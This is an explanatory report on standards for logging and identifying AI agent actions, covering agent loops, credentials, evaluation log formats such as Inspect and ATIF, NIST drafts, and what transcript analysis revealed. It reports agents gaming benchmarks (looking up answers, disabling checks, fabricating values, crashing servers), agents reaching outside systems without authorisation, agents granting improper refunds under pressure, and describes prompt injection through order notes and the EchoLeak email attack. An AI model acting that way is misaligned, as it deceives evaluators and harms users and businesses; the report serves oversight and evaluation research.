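# Standards for logging and identifying AI agent actions during evaluation and deployment

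## What are agent logs and agent identities, and what are they for?

AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, which are outside programs that search files, run code, send messages or move money. An agent log is the ordered record of what an agent received and did. An agent identity is a name or number, usually backed by a credential such as a cryptographic key, that lets other parties tell which agent they are dealing with and on whose behalf it acts. Investigators need both, because a logged payment is of little use to them if nobody can tell which agent made it or who asked for it.

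Computer systems have kept logs and issued user accounts for decades, and most work on agents builds on that practice. The practice fits agents less well because the model chooses its actions while it runs, often under a person's own login, and may pass part of the job to another agent. In one respect agents make record-keeping easier, because developers can design them to record their activity in detail automatically, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. But the same article calls visibility into agents limited, partly because they work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot match.

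In a hypothetical example, Alice, who works for an online shop, asks agent R to refund 40 euros for order 1042. R passes the job to agent P, which handles payments, and P calls a tool named issue_refund.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, lists what a harness controls, including the tools available to the model, the context (everything the model has to work from when it generates a reply) and the permissions, which determine whether an action runs silently, waits for a person's approval or is blocked.

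Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For agent P it would run like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a description of each tool and its parameters, and R's request to refund order 1042.
2. The harness sends the context to the model provider, where the model generates either a final message or a tool call. Here it generates a call to issue_refund, with an order number and an amount.
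3. The harness runs the call, which in this case means sending a request to a payment server.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and sends the whole history back to the model, which generates the next step.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and one request from a user can set off hundreds of calls on the way. In Codex a shared number, the call_id, joins each call to its result. In the same format P's refund would look roughly like this:

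```json
{"type": "function_call", "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": "{\"order\": 1042, \"amount\": 40, \"currency\": \"EUR\"}",
 "call_id": "call_71"}
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_71",
 "output": "refund accepted"}
```

These lines record an action and its outcome, but they don't name Alice, R or even P. Shared trace formats and agent credentials are meant to add those names to the log.

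Two features of Codex further complicate the record. The harness receives the model's reasoning only as a summary and an encrypted block, so the person running it cannot read the reasoning in full. And when the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. A log of only the latest request would then lack the early steps, so the harness has to record each step as it occurs.

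### What each party can record

Four parties have some view of the refund, and none of them has all of it.

| Party | What it can record | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Each context that arrives from the harness, the model's reasoning, the tool call, and the result as the harness reports it | Proof that the harness really ran the call; Alice's name, unless the harness passes it on |
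| Operator of the harness (the shop) | Alice's request, the handover from R to P, every call and result, any approvals, the credential that P used | The full reasoning, where the provider encrypts it; events inside the payment server |
| Operator of the payment server | The order number, amount, time and credential; the state of the order before and after | Alice's words, the handover from R, the reason for the refund |
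| Customer | 40 euros on a bank statement | Whether a person or an agent sent the money, and everything that led up to it |

That is the best case. The provider may keep no record. Bolin explains that for customers who have chosen zero data retention, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not their data. If R and P run on models from different companies, each company holds only half of the record.

Some facts are available only from the tool or the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers record the state of a tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. It gives the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. The businesses an agent deals with are in the worst position to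 get such facts. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that businesses serving consumers may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human, especially when the user has given the agent a password.

Suppose the customer receives 400 euros instead of 40. Alice may have mistyped the amount, R may have garbled it in the handover, P may have put the wrong number into the call, or the payment server may have mishandled a correct call. The bank statement is consistent with all four explanations. The payment server's log can confirm or rule out the last, but distinguishing the other three requires the harness's or the provider's log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. It adds hostile causes to the list: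 a malicious agent further down the chain, a malicious tool, or poisoned input data.

### The vocabulary of identity

NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines warns that many terms in this field lack a single, consistent definition. The refund example is enough to define the ones that matter here.

An identifier is a name or number that refers to an agent, such as "shop-agent-P". It doesn't prove who sent a request, since any program can include that string. Authentication is the proof that a party is the one its identifier names. NIST's definition for people, reproduced in a Digital Government Hub glossary, is based on showing possession and control of something bound to an account. For P, that could be a cryptographic key that no other program holds. A key shared by several programs would not identify P. Many services accept a static API key, a long string, in place of a login,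 and NIST's blog post points out that anyone who has the key can call the service. If P and six other programs use the shop's one key, the payment server can at most establish that somebody with that key sent the request.

Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do. The shop might let P refund up to 100 euros but forbid it to change a delivery address. Delegation passes limited authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another, as from Alice to R and from R to P. Pustozerova and colleagues want the record of each tool call to show whether the agent used a particular user's permissions or a separate identity of its own. If P logs in with Alice's password, the payment server's log contains Alice's name, and nobody who reads it later can tell her own refunds from P's.

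Attribution means establishing which agent, operator and person are responsible for an action, and it requires both logs and identities. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking each action to the agent that took it, and the agent to a specific user. They also ask how to secure non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. Non-repudiation fails when a user and an agent share a password, because the user can always claim that the agent took the action.

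Asking Alice to approve every step helps less than it seems to. According to NIST's blog post, people who face a stream of approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, and their approvals then lose their value as evidence. A log entry showing that Alice approved the refund is stronger evidence if it was her second approval of the day than if it was her two-hundredth.

Provenance is the record of where data or an action came from and what it passed through. If the customer had hidden an instruction in the notes on order 1042, telling any agent that read them to refund 400 euros, that would be a prompt injection, an attack that places commands in material the model reads. P's identifier would be correct, its key would be genuine and, if the shop had set the limit high enough, the refund would be within its authority. Only the origin of the figure would reveal the attack. Booth and colleagues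 therefore want organisations to track the sources of prompts and data, so that they can assess the risk before an agent acts.

### Two reasons to keep a log

People who test agents and people who run them keep logs for different reasons. An evaluator gives an agent a set of tasks and reports a score. The log helps others check that the score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, and that someone else could reproduce it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as the qualities that consistent practices should support, and says such practices are only beginning to emerge. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating and measurement faults. In a test version of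 the refund, a grading program might award a pass if it finds a payment of 40 euros in a simulated database. The transcript would show whether P used issue_refund or wrote the expected row directly into the database.

An operator or a regulator starts from a real event. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that if an agent causes harm, investigators must determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. Alice is only a line in the refund test's script, so the evaluator can leave her out of the log without losing anything, but for a regulator, a real person in her position may be the most important entry.

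| Field | Evaluator | Operator or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, tool calls, arguments, results, errors, times | Needed to see how the agent earned its score | Needed to see what the agent did |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Needed to repeat the test | Needed to find other incidents with the same cause |
| Task, grading method, score | Needed | Not needed |
| Random seed and temperature (settings that govern chance in the model's output) | Needed | Needed only to reconstruct a run |
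| Agent identifier and the credential behind each call | Rarely needed | Needed |
| Person who made the request, chain of delegation, approvals | Rarely needed | Needed |

Two published lists show how much a log's purpose affects which fields it includes. Ezell and colleagues want to find the causes of an incident and re-run it if necessary, so they include the seed, the temperature, and the exact model version. Pustozerova and colleagues want to trace a breach to its origin, so they leave out the seed and temperature but include the delegation chain, the authentication tokens, and everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory. They also acknowledge that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined. It could be to reproduce an event or to prove it in court, and a court may set standards of evidence that an engineer would not.

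An evaluator can repeat a run more easily than an operator can, by resetting a simulated shop and starting again. Rerunning a real refund would pay the customer twice, so the operator's log has to record everything anyone may later want to know the first time the refund runs.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure without the agent's logs. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences. Even then some doubt would remain, because the reasoning a model writes out does not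 always match the process that produced its action.

Testing and use can also overlap. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and some of those agents were under evaluation at the time. Once a test agent reaches a real server, the server's owner needs to know whose agent it is, and the evaluator needs to log the fields in the lower rows of the table.

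### An early proposal

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to consider identifiers and logs together. It was written when GPT-4 was a typical model inside an agent and when, as the paper notes, agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. It is now mainly of historical interest, though much of its scheme survives in later work. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines three ways to get it.

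An agent identifier shows chosen parties that an agent, or a particular agent, is involved in an exchange. It could be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to a server. An "agent card" attached to the identifier would describe the underlying system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and firms behind it. A regulator who received complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

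With real-time monitoring, that company or a tool provider checks activity and can intervene, for instance by holding a large payment until the user confirms it. This requires no stored log, which appeals to customers with secrets to protect, but it catches only problems that someone can recognise immediately. Activity logs help with the problems it misses. Chan and colleagues expected some harms to surface late, so they thought logs might have to be kept after the agents they describe are gone. They also expected that investigators would have to combine several logs to follow an agent and its sub-agents.

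The scheme depends on the company that runs the agent, because that company can see all inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the traffic with its own service. It works less well when people run downloadable models on their own machines. For those cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could ask large customers for proof of safeguards, and tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers. They acknowledge that an agent can avoid the check by operating a website as a human would, and that if agents do much of a person's business, records about the agents amount to records about the person. If useful tools accepted only agents from certified companies, users would also face strong pressure to use those companies' agents, even though the companies' practices might not serve them. Chan and colleagues call for further study and do not recommend immediate adoption.

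*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) later attached the identifier to a single instance, such as one chat session, instead of a whole product. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explained that an ordinary access token is no substitute because it cannot link an agent's dealings with different counterparties, or tie a sub-agent to the agent that created it, which is the link between P and R. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still judged it too early to say whether such mechanisms would be effective or practical at scale. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, wrote in its March 2026 reply to a NIST inquiry that current practice with agents frequently violates foundational security principles.

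## What do evaluation frameworks record when they test an agent?

An evaluation framework is software that gives an agent its test tasks, runs its tool calls and grades the outcome. An evaluator testing agent P would use one to simulate the shop, order 1042 and the payment server. The evaluator could then see every side of the refund, which no party to a real refund can.

Even a complete transcript is hard to interpret on its own. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the context a reader needs: the task and its scoring, the model's settings, the harness, the tools in the environment, and the prompts and error messages the agent received. In the paper's example, agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each. The context includes the limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt and the fact that nobody explicitly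 told the agents they were being evaluated. A reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether an agent gave up or ran out of tokens.

### Inspect's log, field by field

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for each task it evaluates, even if an error or a keystroke stops the run. The file format is at version 2, but the software changes much faster. UK AISI dates release 0.3.285 to 25 October 2026 and already lists later fixes.

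The data has four levels, which UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* sets out. An evaluation contains samples, a sample being one attempt at one test item, and each sample contains messages and events. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents well over a hundred fields, of which these are the main groups:

| Part of the log | What Inspect records there |
|---|---|
| `eval` | Task name, version, source file and arguments; dataset and the IDs of its samples; model name and generation settings; sandbox type; limits; git commit; software package versions |
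| `plan` | The steps that produce an answer, such as an agent loop, with their parameters |
| `samples` | For each attempt: input, expected answer, messages, events, final output, scores, token use, times, errors, and any limit that stopped it |
| `results` | The graders, their metrics, and how many samples finished without error |
| `stats` | Start and end times; tokens used by each model |
| `error` | The message and traceback, if an error halted the whole evaluation |
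| `config_updates`, `log_updates` | Settings that someone changed during the run; later edits to tags and metadata |

Some of the smaller fields in an Inspect log are important for checking a result. The git commit identifies a saved state of the test's source code. If an evaluator runs the code with uncommitted edits, the commit will not match the code that ran, so a field named `dirty` marks uncommitted changes. The log also lists model fallbacks, which are cases where another model took over from the one under test.

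In the `status` field, "success" refers to the evaluation, not the agent's score. After a crash, an evaluator can have Inspect record the unfinished samples as errors and close the log with the status "success". In that case, the number of samples that finished without error is a better guide to how much of the evaluation was completed.

### One tool call in the log

In a simulated version of the refund, P's log might look like this. The values are invented, and most fields are missing.

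```json
{
  "eval": {
    "task": "refund_test", "task_version": 1,
    "model": "example/model-p",
    "revision": {"type": "git", "commit": "9f3c2ab", "dirty": false},
    "packages": {"inspect_ai": "0.3.285"},
    "config": {"epochs": 5, "token_limit": 50000}
  },
  "samples": [{
    "id": "order-1042", "epoch": 1,
    "input": "Refund 40 euros for order 1042.",
    "target": "40",
    "events": [
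      {"event": "model", "output": "(calls issue_refund)"},
      {"event": "tool", "id": "call_71", "function": "issue_refund",
       "arguments": {"order": 1042, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"},
       "result": "refund accepted"},
      {"event": "sandbox", "action": "exec",
       "cmd": "refund --order 1042 --amount 40"},
      {"event": "score", "score": {"value": 1}}
    ],
    "model_usage": {"example/model-p": {"total_tokens": 2310}},
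    "limit": null, "error": null
  }]
}
```

The four entries under `events` stand for different kinds of action:

- A model event is one call to the language model. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists its contents, which include the messages the model received, the tools available to it, the settings, the output and the number of retries. Another field shows whether the output came from a cache, in which case the model generated nothing new.
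- A tool event has the name of the tool, its arguments and its result.
- A sandbox event is a command or file operation inside the sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's actions away from other systems.
- A score event holds the grade.

Having both a tool event and a sandbox event helps locate faults. If a bug in issue_refund multiplied every amount by ten, the tool event would show the 40 euros that P requested and the sandbox event would show a command to pay 400.

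The harness can also introduce errors between the model and the tool. UK AISI lists a fix after release 0.3.285 for tool approval, which had been receiving unvalidated or differently converted arguments. With such a fault, an approver may check different values from those the tool receives. Another fix stops a truncated log from being read as an empty one. Anyone who relies on an old log therefore needs to know which version of Inspect wrote it, which the `packages` field records.

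For most model calls, Inspect logs its own representation of the exchange with the provider. By default, it keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. This saves storage and is enough to check that the right data is being sent. Evaluators who want every raw call have to turn that option on before the run.

Inspect can cap the messages, tokens, model turns, time or dollars that a sample uses, and it records which cap stopped each sample. If someone changes a cap during the evaluation, the log keeps the original setting and adds the new one, along with who changed it, when, and optionally why. Suppose P fails the refund test because it reached 50,000 tokens, and the evaluator doubles the cap halfway through the evaluation. The samples run before and after the change are no longer comparable, and a reader could learn why only from the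 record of the change.

### Two other formats

Harbor, another framework for evaluating agents, has its own transcript format, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format. The format, described in Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, covers user messages, agent responses, tool executions and feedback from the environment. It is also meant for training, so developers can use the same file to debug an agent and to train a model on the agent's successful runs.

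An ATIF file describes one run. In code from Go (2026), the programming language project, its top-level fields are the schema version, identifiers for the session and the trajectory, the agent, a list of steps, notes, final metrics and a reference to a continuation file. According to Go's package notes, ATIF is a remedy for the competing log formats of agent frameworks such as OpenHands and SWE-agent. Harbor stores the grading files separately. Transluce, which makes a tool for importing these records, describes a Harbor trial as a directory with one folder for the agent, one for the verifier that checks its work, a configuration file and a result file. If an evaluator publishes only the trajectory, readers can't see the evidence behind the grade.

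Even with a shared format, what gets recorded depends on the program that writes the file. NVIDIA's *Module atif* documents an exporter for ATIF version 1.7, the newest version of the format in any of these tools. The exporter takes tool calls from the model's output and skips the event that marks the start of a tool's execution, so if the harness altered an argument after the model wrote it, the file might not show the change. Another NVIDIA library, documented in *nat.atif.trajectory*, accepts versions 1.0 to 1.6, so it would reject a file labelled 1.7. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* give the model's name as "unknown", which the format allows but which doesn't help anyone trying to repeat the run. NVIDIA also has a lower-level format for raw events, still at version 0.1, and its main purpose is lossless replay, according to the *Agent Trajectory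 Observability Format (ATOF) Core Specification*.

Every Eval Ever is a project to standardise how test results are reported. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of researchers, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Test results are spread across leaderboards, papers and local files in incompatible formats, and frameworks can produce different scores for nominally the same test. The project therefore provides a single schema, a program to check records against it, and a public database. Each record includes its schema version.

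One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that the model grok-2-1212 had an accuracy of about 0.038, on a scale from 0 to 1, on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It lists Arcadia Impact as the third-party source and Inspect 0.3.87 as the software. With these details, a reader can compare the score with another and see whether they came from different versions of Inspect, but can't tell why the model did so badly. To help explain such results, the schema has room for data on individual test items, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever*. It also has extension fields, which Drupal, a website software project, proposes to use for details specific to its own tests.

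| | Inspect | ATIF | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | A whole evaluation with all its samples | One agent run | One reported result |
| Tool arguments | Yes | Yes, in the steps | Only in optional item-level data |
| Full tool results | Yes, with large ones stored as attachments | Yes, if the exporter copies them in full | Only in optional item-level data |
| Reasoning text | If the provider returns it | If the provider returns it and the exporter copies it | Only in optional item-level data |
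| Harness version | Package versions and git commit | Agent name and version | Name and version of the evaluation library |
| Sub-agents | Within the parent's sample, with token use split by role | Depends on the exporter; NVIDIA's keeps them in the parent's file | Extension fields |
| Cost | Tokens per model; optional cap in dollars | Tokens per step, with totals for the run | Extension fields |

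For the refund test, an evaluator could keep the Inspect log as the full record and publish an Every Eval Ever entry that summarises it. The reverse is impossible because nobody can rebuild a transcript from a score. All three are designed for tests. Operators of deployed agents more often use OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording software activity.

### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to record and publish

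A file format doesn't oblige anyone to fill in its fields or publish what they record. NIST has drafted voluntary advice on both in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers agent systems as well as language models. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to that draft in July 2026.

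*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, reviews the draft practice by practice. The draft recommends that evaluators document their test protocol settings and track results over time. In their reports, they should quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual test items alongside the averages. The draft endorses releasing transcripts less strongly, describing it as an emerging practice.

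The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe and follows its rules. A final score can show that P refunded the right amount, but not whether it checked the customer's identity first, which may matter just as much to a shop.

Publishing transcripts can make a test less reliable, because developers may train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and scores then rise without any gain in ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason, and a published transcript would usually reveal both. Publishing only the result for each item would protect the questions and still let outsiders see which tasks an agent failed, but they couldn't check whether the grades were right. An evaluator could also give full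 transcripts to a few reviewers who must keep them confidential.

The network, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about what to keep. Its guidance asks for full logs of the model under test and of any judge model (a language model that does the grading). It also asks evaluators to record the model's version and provider, the commit of the test code, prompt templates, and the settings for generation and scoring, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations, but notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

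It also calls for records of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. Suppose an evaluator tests P with twenty different prompts and reports the best score. Some of that score will be luck, and the log of the best run won't show the other nineteen. The network's remedy is to adjust prompts on one part of the test items, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report only the score on the rest.

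### Rescoring an old run

Another team can check the grading without rerunning the test by applying a new grading rule to the existing record, provided the record contains the evidence the new rule needs.

Suppose the original grader passes P whenever the simulated database contains a payment of 40 euros, and a reviewer later realises that it never checked the order number. To regrade the run, the reviewer needs the payment table as it stood at the end. Inspect has a field for the final state of a sample, but the database is in the sandbox, which Inspect may delete when the task finishes, so the evaluator has to copy the table into the log first. Otherwise the reviewer has only the arguments in the tool event, which show the order P asked to refund but not the order the server refunded.

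Inspect lets a reviewer replace a score and recompute the averages. It keeps the earlier score in a history, and if someone withdraws a faulty sample, the log can record who did so and why. If the test's creator wrote a custom formula for the average, Inspect may have to run the original task file's code to apply it, so UK AISI warns reviewers to allow this only for logs they trust.

Rescoring is less clear-cut when the grader is a language model. The reviewer needs the grader's model version, instructions and earlier output, and the grader may grade the same transcript differently the second time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing a sample of the model's grades with human ones.

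Mistakes in answer keys are a good reason to keep results for every task. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. When they limited the analysis to tasks with verified answers, almost all agents looked better at predicting their own success, because the faulty key had marked some confident, correct agents as failures. A team with only an average score couldn't have separated the faulty tasks from the rest.

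Rescoring can't establish what P would have done with a larger token allowance or a differently worded request. Those questions require a rerun, and a rerun needs more information:

| What the log must contain | To rescore | To rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and expected answers | Needed | Needed |
| Transcript and final state of the environment | Needed | Useful for comparison |
| Grading code, or the judge model's version and instructions | Needed | Needed |
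| Exact model version, provider and generation settings | Not needed | Needed |
| Versions of the task code, harness and tools | Only where the grader depends on them | Needed |
| Limits, including changes made during the run | Not needed | Needed |
| Sandbox image and network access | Not needed | Needed |

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with all of that information, the second team shouldn't expect an identical transcript. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, partly because of how a provider batches requests from different customers. Two providers may also serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change what the model is able to do but wouldn't show up in a log that records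 only the model's name.

Researchers at Princeton University reported that an agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently produces different outcomes. If P succeeds on 70 per cent of attempts at the refund task, and each attempt is independent, two attempts will have the same outcome only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the difference between the scores of two runs would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If one team scores 70 per cent and a second scores 65, the difference is therefore not evidence of a mistake. To make a useful comparison, both teams have to run each task several times and publish the spread. The Princeton group ran each task five times.

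When a run fails partway, Inspect's retry function can start a new run that reuses the completed samples, which saves money. The resulting log may therefore combine work from two sessions, perhaps days apart. Inspect matches old samples to new ones by ID, and it may match them wrongly if the evaluator relied on automatic numbering and shuffled the dataset by a method that Inspect doesn't detect.

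The outside world can also change between runs. Suppose the refund test requires P to look up the shop's returns policy on a live website. The shop may shorten its returns period from 30 days to 14 before the second team runs the test, so an agent that correctly approved the refund in March would be wrong to approve it in June. No setting in the log would explain the difference, so the second team could trace it to the policy only if the first team's log contained the text of the policy page, not just its address.

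Internet access can also let an agent find the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), a trade-press account of AI 800-2, describes the decision to allow it as particularly consequential for this reason. An agent that finds a published solution on its second run may score higher than on its first, even though the model hasn't changed. NIST has separately suggested that benchmark designers standardise what agents may do, so that two teams don't unknowingly test an agent with different permissions.

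Evaluators can avoid much of this by building the test environment from a fixed sandbox image with no network connection. If the task needs the web, they can save the pages from the first run and serve them again. This works only if the agent makes the same requests. If P went straight to the returns policy on the first run but opens the shop's help page on the second, the help page won't be among the saved pages.

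A frozen environment is also less realistic, since agents in real use have to cope with pages that change. An evaluator who chooses a live environment can't repeat a test exactly, and should log every tool result in full, because the pages the agent saw may no longer exist when someone questions the score.

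## What have evaluation logs shown that scores did not?

Reading transcripts has led evaluators to discard some scores, raise others and, in one prominent case, decline to endorse any score. A grader that checks only the final result cannot distinguish an agent that solved the task from one that found the answer online, or an agent that failed for lack of skill from one that failed because its browser crashed.

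### Scores that were too high

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, violated instructions, tool failures and similar problems.

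The search of the logs exposed a serious fault in the team's own tests on the airline version of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The team had used a harness from the benchmark's official repository that shows the model some worked examples before it starts, and some of those examples were questions from the test. The team discarded all the results from these runs, which had cost 1,000 dollars. Nothing in the scores had indicated the leak, and without the log analysis the team might have published the results.

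Agents also found their own shortcuts. On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where an agent came across the official answer online. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results by running its code, one agent couldn't get the script to work, so it typed made-up values into a file.

CAISI went back through its old evaluation logs to look for cheating of this kind. NIST published the results in late 2025 as lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases:

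| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a system and find a secret string, the "flag" | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Looked up a newer version of the code, with the bug already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | As above | Disabled checks, or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
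| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a specified vulnerability | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a model's score much, but they are averages over several models. All five cases of code written to suit the tests came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and they amount to 1 per cent of its 498 runs. The rate also depends on the tasks. CAISI found that a few tasks on CVE-Bench had loopholes that several models discovered independently. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request designed to trap the server in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the server stopped responding, which was all the grader checked.

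Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their task attempts, but no guess succeeded. The guesses didn't affect the scores, so they appear only in the transcripts.

Newer models also attempt to cheat. In July 2026 UK AISI reported attempts by all five models it had tested for cheating, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. CAISI's table covers only cheating that succeeded, whereas UK AISI's definition covers actions outside a task's permitted scope whether or not they work, so this rate isn't evidence of a steep rise since CAISI's study.

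*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a change of environment. This is its reply to people who say that a shortcut that works is itself a sign of ability. The SWE-bench case supports the argument. An agent can copy the fix for an old bug from a newer version of the software, but no such version exists when a company asks it to fix a new bug.

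### Scores that were too low

Kirgis and colleagues examined the same airline test for errors in the opposite direction. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a strict measure, pass^5, which is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. They began with tasks that almost no agent could pass and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Language models then read each transcript alongside the official answer, without seeing the grade, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked each doubtful task by hand.

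Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark was measuring almost nothing. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers started from tasks that agents failed and so were less likely to catch faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't. But they later learned that another team had already found many of the same errors, which makes false alarms less likely.

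Agents can also fail because of the test environment. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, agents on three benchmarks encountered an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks. On AssistantBench, they encountered one in 56 per cent of failed tasks and 2 per cent of successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that the agents would otherwise have succeeded, because an agent that gets past a crashed browser may still fail at the next step. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the run at each obstacle, remove the obstacle and resume the run, which they couldn't afford.

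UK AISI found similar problems in its own safety tests. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and reports refusals and faulty tool use among the quality issues. A refusal is particularly misleading in a test of dangerous abilities, because if a model declines to attempt a hacking task, the grader records a failure and a reader may conclude that the model can't hack.

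Such faults matter even more when several institutes want to compare results. In July 2025, members of the international network of AI safety institutes published a joint exercise in testing agents, their third since November 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* explains that the participants tested in several languages and aimed for a common approach to multilingual testing.

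Dubois and colleagues cite the exercise for "virtual machine bugs", which are faults in the simulated computer an agent works on. They also cite it for standard error messages such as "permission denied", which a simple program can find in a log. An institute that compared only pass rates could mistake a bug in one country's set-up for poor performance by the model in that country's language.

### Harm that a score leaves out

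Many web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. Kapoor and colleagues found several costly errors in the airline transcripts. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. These runs came from the harness with the leaked questions, so they can't be used to measure accuracy, but they are good evidence that the agents could make such mistakes, especially since the agents had an unfair advantage.

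Real customers will also argue with an agent. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks and counted how often the agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. In these 13 tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant these improper requests. A shop choosing a model for agent P would probably care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

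### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

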